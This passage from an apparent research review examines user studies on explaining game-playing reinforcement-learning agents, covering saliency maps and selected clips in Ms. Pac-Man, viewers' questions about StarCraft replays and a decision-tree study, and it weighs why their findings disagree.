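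Participants chose up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in their own words. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the one with the higher score. The satisfaction ratings below refer to the strategy task:

| Clips | Saliency map | Object score | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
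|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Selected | No | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Selected | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Selected clips significantly raised the object score and satisfaction, with or without saliency maps. They also helped people choose the better agent, but this effect was significant only without the maps. The maps did not significantly improve any of these results.

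Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps helped. With random clips, the object score fell by half when people also saw maps. The p-value of 0.965 for an improvement corresponds to roughly 0.035 for a decline, so the maps may have confused people.

The scoring could also explain part of the decline. Two of the researchers decided beforehand which objects mattered to each agent, based largely on its rewards. They acknowledge that an agent's network may not attend to those objects as a person would, and the maps mostly highlighted the area around Pac-Man. Someone who read a map of the power-pill agent correctly and chose the normal pills beside Pac-Man would lose a point.

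Some readers misinterpreted the maps. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its attention was spread over many areas, because it seemed to consider more information. In fact, the agent had not yet learned which information was important. Participants in the main study rarely relied on the maps when they justified their answers. During the strategy task, fewer than a third of the justifications from people who had seen maps mentioned the green highlighting.

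In response to these results, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined selected clips with reward decomposition, the method behind the reward bars, rather than with saliency maps. Its two user studies found significant benefits for both the clips and the reward decomposition.

### What StarCraft players ask about a replay

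In those experiments, the researchers decided what people should find out. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) instead recorded the questions people chose to ask. Twenty experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft II worked in pairs to make sense of a 16-minute replay. They could pause, rewind and look around the map, and they wrote down the decisions they considered critical to the outcome.

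Of the 202 questions participants asked, 148 were about what was happening or had happened, such as which units a player was building. Only 21 were about why a player had or hadn't done something. Two talkative pairs asked 140 of the questions, but "what" questions made up 73 per cent with or without those pairs. Professional commentators on two other matches also spent about half of their explanations on what was happening.

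The result may not apply fully to trained agents. Penney and colleagues told participants that one player was an AI with some flaws, but both players were human professionals. About half of the "why" questions followed something unexpected, and a trained agent might well do more unexpected things than a professional. Participants could only ask each other questions, so they may also have held back ones that their partner probably couldn't answer.

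The players missed events that they considered important. Eight of the ten pairs listed building a new base as a critical decision, but only one pair noted all eight new bases in the replay. The researchers traced nine omissions to distractions, eight of which were units that were fighting or seemed about to fight. Some pairs even missed a new base 90 seconds into the game, when there were only 13 objects to watch.

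Participants also noted scouting moves early in the game but mostly stopped noting them once fighting began, although the scouting continued. Anyone watching a replay for signs of memory could miss them in the same way, because an agent walking past a door is much less noticeable than one collecting an item.

Anderson and colleagues cite this study and a related one by Dodge and colleagues (2018) as evidence that people who watch StarCraft focus on different things and so notice different decisions. Partly for this reason, they wrote a simpler game in which everyone had to consider the same decisions.

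### Following a decision tree

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) tested whether people could use a diagram that approximates an agent. They reduced each Ms. Pac-Man screen to 16 numbers, called features, and fitted a decision tree to the agent's recorded actions. The tree is a series of checks, such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, that ends in an action. Fifty participants received the tree and the feature values for four game states, and worked out which action the tree gave for each. The researchers recorded their accuracy, response times and trust ratings.

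Accuracy is an objective measure, so the study goes beyond perceived transparency. But accuracy here measures whether people can follow the tree, not whether they understand the agent. Somebody could answer every question correctly without knowing what feature 13 represents or ever having seen Pac-Man. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack explicit meanings. The trust ratings measure only perception, and the study did not test any other kind of explanation.

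The tree may also differ from the agent. The published diagrams stop after three levels to keep them readable, while the reported scores come from the full trees. Even a full tree can choose the same action as the agent in most states and still play much worse. In a lunar-landing game, one tree matched the agent's action in 78.0 per cent of states but earned 45.6 per cent of the agent's reward.

The four published questions don't seem to fit the published tree either. The tree begins with feature 13, but the questions give no value for it. Most of the values they give are in the thousands, while those in the worked examples for Ms. Pac-Man are below 13. Perhaps participants used a different version of the tree. This experiment can't support Qian and colleagues' conclusion that their method preserves human comprehension and trust.

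### Why the results differ

Studies of saliency maps disagree much less when we compare only those that used the same measure. Neither Iyer and colleagues nor Anderson and colleagues found that the maps reliably helped people predict the next action. For written descriptions, Anderson and colleagues found a weak advantage with maps (p = 0.086), and Huber and colleagues found a similar one among participants who saw selected clips, who scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without them (p = 0.088). These two borderline results are somewhat more convincing together than either is alone, and the benefit may well be real but small.

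The survey by Greydanus and colleagues probably showed a larger effect because of its task. Students could recognise the flawed agent just by seeing that the hint pixels mattered, whereas predicting a move also requires knowing which action each object favours. Huber and colleagues checked their maps by randomising the network's weights and found that the maps did not distinguish well between actions. The blur method showed a similar weakness in the later comparison of five saliency methods on Atari games.

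This can't be the whole explanation, because Anderson and colleagues computed separate maps for each action and still saw no reliable improvement in predictions. Some maps may also be easier to read than others. Puri and colleagues concluded, partly from human studies in chess, that people can interpret SARFA's maps more easily than those of earlier methods.

Saliency maps have had slightly better results with image classifiers. Huber and colleagues cite two studies in which the maps helped people predict a classifier's decisions, although people were right only about 60 per cent of the time. Someone studying a game agent has to identify the objects that contributed to a decision, as they would with a classifier, and also work out how the highlighted area affects a long series of decisions.

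Experience with AI could matter too, but there is little evidence. In Huber and colleagues' study, 17 of the participants who completed the comparison task had taken an AI course or done AI research. Among these 17, those who saw selected clips with maps chose the better agent in an average of 2.5 out of 3 comparisons, while those who saw selected clips without maps averaged 1.6, but each group had only four or five people.

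These studies asked people about an agent's goals, attention or next action, but not about what it remembers. The planted-flaw method could be adapted to test whether people can read memory from a heat map of the hidden state. Researchers could train one agent that must remember an item's location and another that sees the location on screen at every step. They would first confirm by intervention that only the first relies on its memory for the location. Then they could ask people which agent is which, showing half of them the replay with the heat map and the other half only the replay.
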